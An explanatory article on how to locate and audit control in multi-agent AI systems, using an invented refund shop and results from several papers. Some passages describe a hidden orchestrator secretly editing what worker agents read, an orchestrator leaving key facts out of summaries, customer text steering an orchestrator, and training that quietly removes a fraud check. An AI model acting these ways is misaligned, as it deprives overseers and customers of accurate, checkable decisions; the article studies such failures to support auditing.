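# Where control lies in multi-agent AI systems, and how it can be audited

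## What does it mean to locate control in a group of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out, and repeats the cycle using the result. Most agents today are built around a large language model (a system trained on text to produce more text) and have tools such as web search or a code runner. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. Developers build such systems to split up large tasks, run parts of them in parallel, or have one agent check another's work.

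To locate control in a group of AI agents is to find out what determines the group's behaviour. It may be a coordinating program, the rules by which the agents exchange messages, the agents' training, a file store that they all read and write, or roles that the agents fall into while they run. The answer matters most to auditors, who examine, before or after the event, whether a system behaved as someone claimed or required, and why. An auditor who reads the coordinator's code will learn a lot about the group's behaviour if the coordinator determines it, but very little otherwise.

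Here, "control" means whatever determines the behaviour of a group of AI agents. In AI safety, the word often refers instead to techniques for restraining models that their developers do not trust.

The running example is an invented shop that handles refund requests with four agents. The intake agent reads the customer's message and finds the order. The policy agent decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund, the checking agent looks for mistakes and fraud, and the payment agent sends the money. Most requests are easy, but the interesting ones are borderline, such as a return that arrives two days late with a plausible excuse.

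### The parts of an agent system

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system as having four components, S = (A, E, C, Ω).

- A is the set of agents. Each agent has a reasoning policy (usually a language model), a set of actions open to it, a memory, and a decision function that takes the history of its past actions and observations and returns its next action. The environment then returns an observation, and the agent adds the new pair to its history.
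- E is the environment that the agents share. For the shop this means the order database and the payment system. If the agents also read and write the same files, E contains a shared medium, through which one agent can affect another without sending it a message.
- C is the communication topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom.
- Ω is the orchestration policy, which directs the agents' work. Where there is an orchestrator, Kim and colleagues have it settle how to combine the agents' outputs, whether it may override them, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when to stop.

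They compare four topologies. In an independent system, the agents send their results to an aggregator and never message each other. In a centralized system, the agents exchange messages only with an orchestrator. In a decentralized system, every agent can message every other agent. A hybrid system has an orchestrator plus some direct links between agents.

Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (C), passing messages, from coordination (Ω), steering what the agents do. The shop's four agents might all be able to message one another while one of them still gives the orders. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction between orchestration, the overall structure of coordination, and routing, the choice within that structure of which agent handles each piece of work.

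Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, write the routing choice as a function:

a(t) = g(h(t−1))

Here h(t−1) is the system's context after the previous step, a summary of everything that has happened so far, and a(t) is the agent that acts at step t. The function g takes this context and returns a(t). A second function, φ, turns the same context into that agent's input. After the agent produces an output, the system adds the step to the context and applies g again.

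Suppose the shop's history contains the customer's message and the intake agent's finding that the order arrived 32 days ago. Then g returns "policy agent", and φ assembles what that agent will read, perhaps the delivery date and the shop's 30-day rule. The policy agent answers "refuse", which is added to the history. If φ had also included the customer's explanation that she was in hospital, the answer might have been different. A component that always calls the agents in the same order can therefore still influence the outcome through the information it gives them. So from here on, "orchestrator" means a component that decides which agent acts next, on what task and with what information.

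g can take quite different forms. It may be a few lines of code, or a language model that reads the history and names the next agent. It may also be spread over the agents, each with its own rule for when to act, and then g is only a name for the combined effect of those rules. An interaction protocol spreads it in this way: it is a set of rules for which messages agents may exchange and in what order, and each agent follows the rules without a coordinator. The notation fits such systems a little awkwardly. It assumes that exactly one component acts at each step, whereas agents often work in parallel, and it assumes a single history h that no component of a distributed system may actually hold.

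An investigator usually has a trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. In Chen and colleagues' version, each step's record contains the input, the output, the component that acted and an identifier for the step.

### Four versions of the refund service

Most designs differ in two ways. First, either a single component does the selecting or the agents do it between them. Second, the selection is either scripted or learned. If it is scripted, someone fixed it in code or explicit rules that a person can read before the system runs. If it is learned, it came from training, and people have to find it by testing. The shop could build its refund service using any of the four combinations.

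| | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Central | A short program calls intake, policy, checking and payment in that order, and stops if one of them refuses. | A language model acts as orchestrator. It reads the case so far, picks the next agent and writes that agent's task. |
| Distributed | There is no coordinator. Each agent follows a written protocol. The payment agent, for instance, pays only once it holds an approval from the policy agent and a clearance from the checking agent. | There is no coordinator and no written order of work. The developers trained the four agents together on past cases, and the agents pass work to one another in whatever way the training produced. |

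Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give a small example of the difference between the columns. In an older system, a buyer's agent asks for a price by sending a structured message labeled as a request, which a developer can check against the protocol. A language-model agent might instead send the sentence "Find out how much item 66A costs!", and the result depends on how the receiving model interprets it. This is more flexible but harder to predict.

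Real systems rarely fit in one cell. A language-model orchestrator has written instructions that anyone can read, but its training determines what it does with them, so it belongs in the learned column. Labels are not much help either. Bădică and colleagues list CAMEL, a framework for building groups of language-model agents, as an example of centralized control and, for some of its uses, of decentralized control as well. An architecture diagram is better treated as a hypothesis about where control lies, which someone then has to test.

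### Testing for control by swapping a component

The test follows from a definition: a component has control over a behaviour to the extent that changing the component changes the behaviour. To apply it, an auditor picks a behaviour that can be measured and runs the system on a set of cases. The auditor then swaps one component, holds the rest fixed, runs the same cases again and compares. For a component i and its replacement i′:

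effect of the swap = (rate of the behaviour with i′) − (rate of the behaviour with i)

Suppose that the version of the shop with a language model as orchestrator approves 20% of borderline refunds. With a different payment agent, it approves 21%. With the original payment agent but rewritten orchestrator instructions, it approves 55%. These hypothetical effects of 1 and 35 percentage points suggest that the orchestrator's instructions have a good deal of control over borderline approvals and the payment agent has little or none. The 1-point difference may well be noise, since with 1,000 borderline cases per version, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 20% is about 1.8 points.

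"Hold the rest fixed" means keeping the other components the same, including the policy agent's model, instructions and tools, along with the cases and the state of the order database. The policy agent will still receive different inputs and give different answers when the orchestrator's instructions change, and this is part of the effect the test is meant to measure. Language models vary in their answers to the same input, so a single run before and after the swap shows very little.

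The result holds only for the behaviour the auditor measured, so no one can say who controls the refund service until someone specifies a behaviour. For example, the payment agent could have almost no control over whether the shop approves a refund but nearly complete control over which bank account the money reaches.

The result also depends on the replacement. An auditor who swaps the payment agent for a near copy, but changes the orchestrator's instructions from "refuse if in doubt" to "approve if in doubt", has made a small change to the payment agent and a large one to the orchestrator. A fairer test would also give the payment agent an instruction to approve if in doubt. If the rate stays around 21%, perhaps because the payment agent only ever sees requests that have already passed, the conclusion is much safer. Even a fair swap can mislead, for example when two agents perform the same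 check and removing either one changes nothing.

Kim and colleagues in effect ran a large version of this test, swapping the coordination structure. They varied the structure and the model across 260 configurations and six sets of tasks, while keeping the tools, task prompts and total computing budget the same. On financial analysis, a single agent scored an average of 0.349, a team under an orchestrator 0.631, and a team of peers that debated one another 0.609. On a planning task set in Minecraft, the single agent scored 0.568, the orchestrated team 0.282 and the peers 0.332.

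Using a team instead of a single agent had a large effect on success, raising it in one domain and lowering it in the other. The choice between central and peer coordination had a much smaller effect. This is some evidence against assuming that control always lies in the central/distributed contrast, but it is limited. The swap changes the topology, the orchestration policy and the volume of messages all at once, and because the total budget was fixed, each team member had fewer steps than the single agent did. The experiment also measured task success, and a structure with little influence on how often a team succeeds might still have a large influence on how it fails.

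### Control, visibility and responsibility

Control is different from visibility, the ability to see what happened. A logging service can record every message in the shop without controlling any outcome. It is more troublesome when a component controls an outcome but hardly appears in the log. Suppose the orchestrator sends the checking agent a case summary that leaves out the customer's five earlier refunds, and the checking agent clears the request. In a log that holds only the agents' outputs, this looks like the checking agent's mistake, even though the orchestrator decided the outcome.

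Chen and colleagues measured how much this kind of gap hinders an investigator. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked a language-model agent to identify the decisive step in each. With full traces, it identified the right step 30% of the time. With only outputs, and no inputs or descriptions of the system, it did so 17% of the time, although control in those runs had not moved. The researchers also reviewed 184 failures from an earlier collection that recorded only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably attribute the failure.

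An auditor who has only the log, however complete, has to infer what would have happened if an agent had received something different. Chen and colleagues therefore supply each failed run with a working copy of the system that produced it, so that an investigator can go back to a step, change what an agent received and watch what follows.

Responsibility, meaning who must answer for an outcome, is also a separate matter. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest point from which every possible continuation ends in failure. If one agent states something false and a later agent whose job is to catch such errors misses it, they attribute the failure to the later agent, at the step where it misses the error. In the shop, if the policy agent misread a delivery date and the checking agent, whose job includes comparing dates, missed the error, the checking agent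 would be responsible under this rule.

The intervention test would not single out one agent, because a more careful policy agent would have prevented the bad refund, and so would a more careful checking agent. Both had control over it. The rule picks one of them because of the job someone gave it. That seems a sensible convention for debugging, but it concerns duties, and no measurement of control could establish or refute it. The rule also doesn't settle who owes the customer an explanation, which depends on contracts and law.

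### Where the central/distributed contrast comes from

The contrast is decades older than language models. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) wanted a network of processors to solve problems together with "neither global control nor global data storage". Under his protocol, a node with a task announces it, nodes that could do the work send bids, and the first node awards the contract. In his example, a network of sensors tracks vehicle traffic over a wide area. Node 25 announces that it needs signal data from nodes with sensors in a certain area. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract to supply data from two of them.

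In the notation above, g is split between the potential contractor, which decides which announcement to bid on (in the example, the nearest manager's), and the manager, which decides which bids to accept. "Manager" and "contractor" are roles for a single task, and any node can take on either, or both at once for different contracts. A contractor may also split its task and hire others, so hierarchies form during the work without a designer assigning them.

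Later researchers tried to standardise the messages themselves with formal languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, in which every message carries a label for its purpose. Bădică and colleagues consider the FIPA standards a failed attempt, but work on protocols continued. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2020), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, call protocols central to engineering decentralized systems. The practical reason, according to Christie, Singh and Chopra, is that a protocol constrains only the messages, so a developer can build each agent separately, knowing only the others' roles in the protocol.

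The words "orchestration" and "choreography" come from web services, where companies in the early 2000s wanted their software to do business with other companies' software. In *Web Services Orchestration and Choreography*, Peltz (2003) wrote that orchestration "always represents control from one party's perspective". One party runs an engine that calls the services in order, and can replace a service without redesigning the process. Choreography instead tracks the sequence of messages among all the parties, and no single process manages the interaction. Peltz noted that the two terms overlap somewhat.

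The motive for choreography was partly commercial. W3C's *Web Services Choreography Description Language Version 1.0* (2005), a proposed web standard, observes that companies are often unwilling to hand control of their business processes to their partners. It proposes a shared contract that describes the whole exchange from a global viewpoint. Each company builds its own part from this contract, a step that later work calls projection. A company can then change its internal logic freely, provided that the visible sequence of messages stays the same. An auditor can therefore check the messages against the contract, but everything behind them is private.

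*Agent Communication*, a textbook chapter by Chopra and Singh (2011), treats choreographies and the agent communication languages KQML and FIPA-ACL as approaches to the same problem. Both vocabularies have since carried over to language-model agents. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026) of the software vendor Skan AI, describes two current protocols. Agents use the Model Context Protocol to reach tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol to delegate to and negotiate with one another. In the paper's design, an orchestration layer still validates and synchronises the agents' direct exchanges.

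## What can an auditor learn from a central orchestrator?

If every task and every result passes through one component, an auditor can observe the whole group from there. In the refund shop, a log kept at the orchestrator would show which agent handled a case, what it received and what it sent back. How far the log also explains the outcome depends on how the developers built the orchestrator. They may have scripted it, or they may have prompted it, which means giving a language model written instructions and leaving the choices to the model. (Some developers go further and train an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which brings problems of its own.)

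### One refund under two orchestrators

To handle the customer who returned her order two days late because she was in hospital, either kind of orchestrator has to split the case into tasks, assign them, collect and check the results, and decide when to stop.

| Step | Scripted workflow | Prompted orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The code contains the same four tasks for every case. | The model reads the message and writes a task list for this case, perhaps adding "ask for proof of the hospital stay". |
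| Assignment | The code calls intake, policy, checking and payment in order, and fills in a fixed template for each. | The model picks an agent and writes its instructions, including some facts and leaving out others. |
| Collection | The code stores each answer in a named field, such as "days since delivery: 32". | The model reads the answers and writes a summary to carry forward. |
| Checking | The code tests fixed conditions, for instance that the refund is no larger than the price paid. | The model judges whether the answers fit together, and may send one back. |
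| Stopping | The run ends at the first refusal or after payment. | The run ends when the model judges the case settled, or at a limit on the number of rounds. |

With the scripted version, an auditor can answer some questions from the code before any run. For example, the code shows that no case reaches the payment agent without the policy agent's approval, whatever the customer writes. The trace then only has to show which branch a case took and what the agents answered. With the prompted version, the code guarantees little beyond the round limit and each agent's permissions. The decisions are in the orchestrator's inputs and outputs, so a trace that omits those inputs and outputs lacks most of what the auditor needs.

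Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a retailer that moved from something like the first design to the second. The retailer's chatbot used to send each query to exactly one specialist agent. A language model detected the customer's intent, so nobody could read the most important choice in the code, although the engineers call this routing deterministic. In the new design, a coordinator interprets the request, decides which agents to call and in what order, and merges their answers. Several teams can now reuse the same agents. The change added delay, which early tests showed even with two agents, and a good part of it came from the planning.

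In the old design, a single agent supplied the substance of the reply, but in the new one the customer reads the coordinator's synthesis of the agents' answers. An auditor therefore needs the separate answers to check whether the coordinator changed anything when merging them.

### What an auditor can replay

An auditor can replay a scripted orchestrator exactly, provided the code doesn't depend on a clock or a random number. Given the agents' recorded answers, the same version of the code will call the same agents in the same order. If it doesn't, either the code or the log has changed. The auditor can play back the agents' answers but can't count on generating them again, because the language models that produce them usually draw each word at random from a set of likely ones.

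With a prompted orchestrator, the routing has this problem too. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *InconLens* that the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical inputs. Two runs may also reach the same sub-goal through entirely different sequences of agents and tools, so comparing their logs line by line is of little use. Their tool instead aligns runs by the information obtained so far. In the shop, for example, most runs would at some point establish the delivery date, and an auditor could compare how each run reached that point and what it did next. The five developers Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted such summaries, but also the raw logs underneath, with a record of which agent received which task and in what order.

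An auditor can learn how often a prompted orchestrator makes each decision. Suppose the auditor restores the context the orchestrator had after intake and asks for its next decision 200 times. If the orchestrator chooses the policy agent 180 times and goes straight to payment 20 times, it has about a 10% chance of skipping the policy check in that context. The original trace alone might never have shown this, though the samples can't explain why the original run went one way.

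Rerunning also requires the same model and the same environment. Kim and colleagues could not include Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their six benchmarks because Anthropic had already deprecated it. An auditor who looks into a disputed refund a year later may find that the shop's model is no longer available either. The order database will also have changed, so the auditor will need a copy saved at the time.

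### Why the plan may not explain the work

Prompted orchestrators often write a plan before they call other agents. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, represent the plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and an arrow wherever one subtask needs another's result. In their prototype, each box holds a log of the work, such as the search agent's queries or the maths agent's expressions and results. They built it because most systems show users only the final answer or, at best, a linear plan, which makes it hard to work out where a failure began.

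A plan like this is a good index to the trace, but it isn't the cause of what the workers did. They respond to the messages they receive, which may differ from the plan. For example, the plan could include the line "policy agent: decide whether the hospital stay justifies an exception", while the message to the policy agent reads "confirm whether the return is past 30 days". The policy agent confirms that it is, and the shop refuses the refund without anyone considering an exception.

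Even if the message matches the plan, the worker itself may determine the answer. If a policy agent's own instructions require it to refuse every late return, it will refuse this one however the orchestrator words the task.

A plan can also list work that made no difference. In one of Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, the goal was to craft a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. An orchestrator split the same job among three agents, assigning one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. Kim and colleagues judged the first two redundant, because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory. An auditor who read only the plan would think all three agents had contributed to the result.

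An auditor can apply the swap test from the previous section by changing one line of the plan, running the system repeatedly and seeing whether the outcome changes. The prototype by He and colleagues would make this fairly easy, since a user can edit a single subtask and run it on its own. An auditor would also benefit from a record of messages kept by something other than the orchestrator. The retailer's engineers placed a gateway between the coordinators and the agents, partly to trace requests. A full log at that point would let an auditor compare what the coordinator planned with what each agent received.

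### Does central checking reduce errors?

An orchestrator sees every worker's output, so it is a natural place to catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on how well this works in a study, first released in December 2025 and since revised, that compares a single agent with four team designs. The study covers 260 configurations across financial analysis, Minecraft planning, web browsing, office tasks, software repair and command-line work, with eight or nine language models on each type of task. The single agent and the teams had equal budgets, which averaged 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per trial. The single agent spread its tokens over about 7 turns, and the orchestrated team over about 28.

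Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and an orchestrated team 4.4 times, relative to a single agent set at 1.0. They define this trace-level factor as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents, and estimate it from the tokens in the execution traces, but they give no formula. The definition is hard to reconcile with the 17.2, because the independent agents never message one another and the same paper records a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. Kim and colleagues explain the 17.2 as individual mistakes passing unchecked into the combined answer, which differs from the extra work in their definition.

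The paper also defines a task-level factor, which is much easier to interpret:

task-level amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks a single agent fails)

Kim and colleagues put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper give values that are, if anything, a little lower:

| Design | Average success | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
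| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers who debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrated team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus direct links | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, far less than a seventeenfold increase. The orchestrated team did about as well as the single agent, and the peer agents, which had no orchestrator, did very slightly better than both. The independent design was also a weak baseline, because its aggregator only joined the three agents' answers and did not take even a majority vote.

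The breakdown by type of error is better evidence for checking. Agents lost track of earlier information in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, 11.2% when they debated and 8.3% under an orchestrator. The rates for contradictions, in the same order, were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%. Checking the work seems to matter a lot, and whether an orchestrator or a peer does it seems to matter less.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from the language model's general ability, the task and various measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that uses only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The coordination measures, the single-agent score and all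 the interaction terms together therefore add 0.013, much less than the standard deviation of R² across the rounds of cross-validation, which is 0.170.

The trace-level factor had no detectable effect of its own on success (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single-agent score was significant before correction for the 19 terms tested (p = 0.022), but not after. These results only weakly support the claim that orchestrators succeed by containing errors.

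The model is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But for three newer language models, it picked the orchestrator with direct links every time, when either a plain orchestrated team or a team of peers did best.

In a smaller experiment in the paper, close to a swap test of the orchestrator, Kim and colleagues gave the stronger of two models either to the orchestrator or to the workers on the web-browsing tasks. The teams with stronger workers scored higher in all three model families: 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's and 23% against 18% for Google's. Each comparison is weak evidence, because with 100 tasks per configuration the standard error of each difference is around 6 points. The workers also outnumber the orchestrator. Still, the results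 are a reason to doubt that the component giving the orders has the most control over whether the team succeeds.

### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

A simple calculation shows what a central check could achieve and what it depends on. Suppose that each of n workers makes an error with probability e, and that the orchestrator catches and corrects each error with probability c. If all of these events are independent, then

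P(some error survives) = 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With four workers, e = 0.1 and no checking, the chance that at least one worker leaves an error behind is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the orchestrator catches 70% of errors, each worker's chance of leaving one behind falls to 0.03, and the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11%.

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and the real rate probably varies by type of error. In Kim and colleagues' data, the rate of lost information was about two-thirds lower under an orchestrator than among independent agents, but accumulated numerical error was only about a fifth lower. If the orchestrator caught a fifth of errors, at least one error would survive in 28% of runs.

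Independence is the more fragile assumption, because an orchestrator that uses the same language model as its workers may misread the same sentences. If half of the workers' errors are of a kind that the orchestrator never notices, and it catches 70% of the rest, it catches 35% overall and an error survives in 24% of runs. If it shares all of the workers' blind spots, it catches none of their errors, and an error again survives in 34% of runs.

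The workers' errors may also be correlated. Suppose all four make the same mistake in 10% of runs, perhaps because they read the same wrong delivery date, and otherwise make none. An orchestrator that looks for mistakes by comparing the workers' answers will miss this one, because the answers always agree. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) claims theoretical bounds on how much certain layouts suppress errors, such as one in which an action needs a second approval. The derivation allows for correlated errors, but to apply the bounds, an auditor would still need to measure the correlation in the system being audited.

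The orchestrator can also introduce errors, for instance by merging two correct answers into a wrong one. If it spoils 10% of runs, the overall error rate rises from 11% to 20%. If it spoils about 26%, the errors it adds cancel the whole benefit of checking.

Some of an orchestrator's errors are worse than a worker's because they affect every task instead of one. For example, if a shop counts its 30-day deadline from delivery but the orchestrator's instructions count it from the order date, the orchestrator will pass the wrong deadline to every agent in every case. Text from outsiders, such as a customer's message, can also steer an orchestrator that reads it.

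An auditor who relies on the orchestrator's log has the same weakness. The auditor needs the original message and the order record to notice a fact that the orchestrator left out of its summaries. The log also won't include exchanges that bypass the orchestrator through direct links or shared files.

### When workers don't know about the orchestrator

In many systems the workers receive tasks or summaries with no sign of who wrote them. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested whether this changes how they behave, in 365 simulated runs with five agents each, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were three arrangements:

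- A visible leader, known to everyone, summarized the discussion at set turns.
- A hidden orchestrator did the same, but its summaries reached the workers as a notice that "Team policy has been updated". The workers' instructions described them simply as equal team members.
- In a flat group, nobody coordinated.

Fukui also varied whether the agents received a long set of ethical instructions. In 180 runs, the agents played residents of a facility whose automated management made increasingly coercive demands, ending with an order to choose one of them to send into the freezing cold. In the other 185, the agents reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted flaws in 125 runs and none in 60.

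Agents could speak publicly, whisper to a particular agent or write a monologue that only the researcher saw. Among agents with the ethical instructions, workers under a hidden orchestrator used monologue for 11.2% of their actions, compared with 6.1% in the flat group and 5.4% under a visible leader. They also used fewer words from a list of protective language, averaging 24.0, compared with 30.7 and 26.1 in the other two groups, respectively. The hidden orchestrator used monologue for 43.7% of its actions.

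Fukui combines several such counts into a "dissociation index", which was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader (0.975, 95% interval 0.48 to 1.55). In the code review, Fukui scored every team as having found at least one planted flaw, so an auditor who looked only at those results would have seen no difference between the arrangements.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the index. It relies on keyword counts that, as Fukui acknowledges, nobody has systematically validated against human judgement. It also counts protective language as a sign of dissociation, although the paper's title presents the loss of protective behaviour as a harm. The hidden orchestrator was told that members could not directly see its statements, which gave it an obvious reason to say less in public. And because the story was set in a coercive facility,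 the workers may have taken the policy notices for further orders from the management. If so, they were reacting to an authority they thought they could see.

The design also has weaknesses. Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting the data from the facility runs, though before analysing them, and did not include the comparisons between individual workers. In the code review, all 60 runs with a clean specification also triggered the keywords meant to indicate a found flaw, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of flaw detection than it seems. All the main results come from one model in artificial scenarios. They suggest that hiding the coordinator can change how workers write, but they are weak evidence about the safety of deployed systems.

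One of Fukui's checks may be more useful to auditors than the main result. To confirm that the orchestrator had stayed hidden, Fukui searched the workers' public and private text for words such as "orchestrator", "censored" and "hidden". The search found 16 hits in 260 samples, all about something else, mostly censorship in China. This suggests that an auditor with only the workers' side of the trace, including their private monologues, would have found no sign that another agent was editing what the workers read, though a keyword search could miss a suspicion worded differently.

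## What changes when the orchestrator is trained rather than written?

A developer changes how a prompted orchestrator behaves by editing its instructions. A developer trains an orchestrator by letting it handle many cases, scoring the results and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that choices from high-scoring runs become more likely. A trained orchestrator still assigns all the work from one place, so a log can record every assignment. But the rule behind those assignments is in the weights, where nobody can read it.

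### How reinforcement learning trains an orchestrator

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. For the refund shop it would go as follows:

1. The orchestrator receives the state S, which contains the customer's request and everything the agents have produced so far.
2. It gives each agent a a probability, π(a | S), and the system draws the next agent at random using these probabilities. That agent's answer goes into the state, and the orchestrator chooses again.
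3. When the run ends, a program gives it a reward R, perhaps 1 if the refund decision matches an experienced reviewer's and 0 if it doesn't.
4. After N runs, the training program updates the weights θ.

The basic update, known as the policy gradient, is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σₙ Rₙ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | Sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | Sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the choice at step t more likely. The program multiplies this term by the run's reward, adds up the steps, averages over the runs and moves the weights by α times the result. Suppose the orchestrator has a 60% chance of picking the policy agent and a 40% chance of picking the payment agent. It picks the policy agent, and the run earns a reward of 1. In the simplest version, with one adjustable score per agent and α = 0.5, the policy agent's chance rises to about 69%.

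Every choice in a run gets the same reward, R. If a successful run included a pointless second check, the update makes that check more likely too. Over many runs these accidents should mostly cancel out, because runs without the second check succeed just as often. Working out how much each decision contributed to the result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as runs get longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that when many decisions share one final reward, the effect of any single decision becomes hard to tell from noise.

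### Puppeteer learns whom to call

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator called Puppeteer in this way. Each worker combines a language model with a style of reasoning, such as critique or summarizing, and sometimes with tools. Training changes only the orchestrator, which picks a worker at each step. The run ends when it picks a special "terminator" instead.

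The reward includes a charge for computation. Apart from a slight discount that depends on timing, it is

R ≈ r − λ(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T)

where r is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, Cₜ is the cost of step t, and λ, set to 0.1, determines how much cost matters.

Since the workers stay the same, comparing Puppeteer early and late in training is close to a swap test of the orchestrator. Dang and colleagues used four benchmarks, covering arithmetic, general knowledge, small software projects and sentence writing. With a pool of larger models as workers, the average score rose from 0.689 to 0.773. With a pool of smaller models, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and it fell on two of the four benchmarks. When all the small workers ran on the same model, it rose from 0.507 to 0.615. So the orchestrator's control over success seems to depend a lot on which workers it can choose from.

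Token use fell in almost all settings. The orchestrator learned to stop earlier with the larger models. With the smaller models, it called about as many workers as before but chose ones that used fewer tokens.

### Conductor also writes the instructions

Puppeteer learns only which agent acts next. The Conductor, which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, describe, also learns what to tell each agent and which earlier answers to show it. It is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and its workers include the far larger GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem it writes a plan of up to five steps, in the form of three lists. For the late return from the customer who was in hospital, the lists might look like this:

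| Step | Worker | Instruction | Earlier answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Find the delivery date and the reason for the late return. | None |
| 2 | 2 | Decide whether the shop's rules allow an exception. | Step 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Look for mistakes and signs of fraud. | Step 2 |

Nielsen and colleagues gave a reward of 0 if a program could not read the lists, 0.5 if the plan ran but the final answer was wrong, and 1 if it was right. The training compares several plans for the same problem:

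advantage of plan i = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

If four plans receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first plan more likely and the last one less likely. Training used 960 problems and 200 rounds of updates.

The Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. The comparison is loose because the single-model scores came partly from the team's own runs and partly from public leaderboards. In a controlled test on three benchmarks absent from the training data, the Conductor averaged 61.9% and the best single worker averaged 52.3%. The Conductor used about three steps per problem and beat workers that had up to five attempts to revise their own answers, so the gain probably doesn't come only from making more calls.

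Another version of the orchestrator can name itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier plan and the latest answer, and either writes a new plan or returns that answer, up to a fixed number of calls. This raised the controlled average to 63.0%, mostly because scores rose on one coding benchmark.

### What an auditor can still see

The Conductor's plan is in some ways easier to audit than a prompted orchestrator's messages, because it exists in full before any worker starts and specifies what each worker will see. In the invented plan above, worker 1 has to look for mistakes but can't see the delivery date from step 1 unless worker 2 happens to repeat it. An auditor could notice this before the run, and a program could reject any plan with the same gap. If the Conductor calls itself, there will be several plans, and the log has to include them all.

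Puppeteer's trained orchestrator assigns a probability to every candidate agent, so anyone with access to the model could directly read the chance that it skips the policy check, rather than estimating it from repeated samples as they would with a prompted orchestrator.

An auditor cannot simply read why either system made its choices. Nothing in Puppeteer's weights corresponds to a line such as "send disputed dates to the checking agent". The Conductor writes out some reasoning before its lists, but an auditor would have to test whether that reasoning determined the lists, as with any plan. The effect of a change is also harder to see. When a developer edits a prompt, the auditor can compare the old text with the new, but another round of training leaves only a different set of numbers. An auditor therefore also needs the reward, the training cases and the saved earlier versions of the model.

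### Routes that no designer chose

Rewarding only the team's result does not specify how the team should reach it. As Puppeteer trained, its routes became more compact, with more of the work going back and forth among a few "hub" agents. They also became more cyclic, returning more often to agents that had already worked on the problem. Dang and colleagues attribute the better scores to these structures, and suggest that cycles let agents check and refine one another's work.

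The designers had partly asked for compact routes, because the reward penalizes computation, but they had not asked for cycles. The cycles may be a side effect of relying on fewer agents. An orchestrator that makes four random choices among ten agents will pick some agent more than once about half the time, and with only two agents a repeat is certain. Scores and cycles rose together during training, so it is unclear from the trend whether the cycles helped. An auditor could test this by blocking repeat visits and checking whether the scores drop.

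A similar drift could do real damage in the refund shop. Suppose each call to an agent reduces the reward by 0.02, and the checking agent corrects a wrong decision in 1 case out of 100. Calling it then adds 0.01 to the average reward but subtracts 0.02, so training will tend to remove the fraud check, even though nobody wrote an instruction to skip it. The loss from a missed fraud might be far larger than the reward reflects. An auditor who has read the reward can predict that the check will be dropped before seeing any traces.

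*Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewarding quality alone encourages a controller to overuse the strongest agent. The architecture diagram may then show a team while one agent does nearly all the work. The paper's controller judges each draft, decides whether to stop and, if not, picks the next agent. At each turn, it receives separate rewards for judging correctly and for choosing an agent that solves the problem, and a penalty for using any agent whose use the researchers want to limit. They report that it used the strongest agent for fewer than 25% of calls and came close to that agent's performance. The penalty discourages overuse but doesn't guarantee a limit once the system is deployed.

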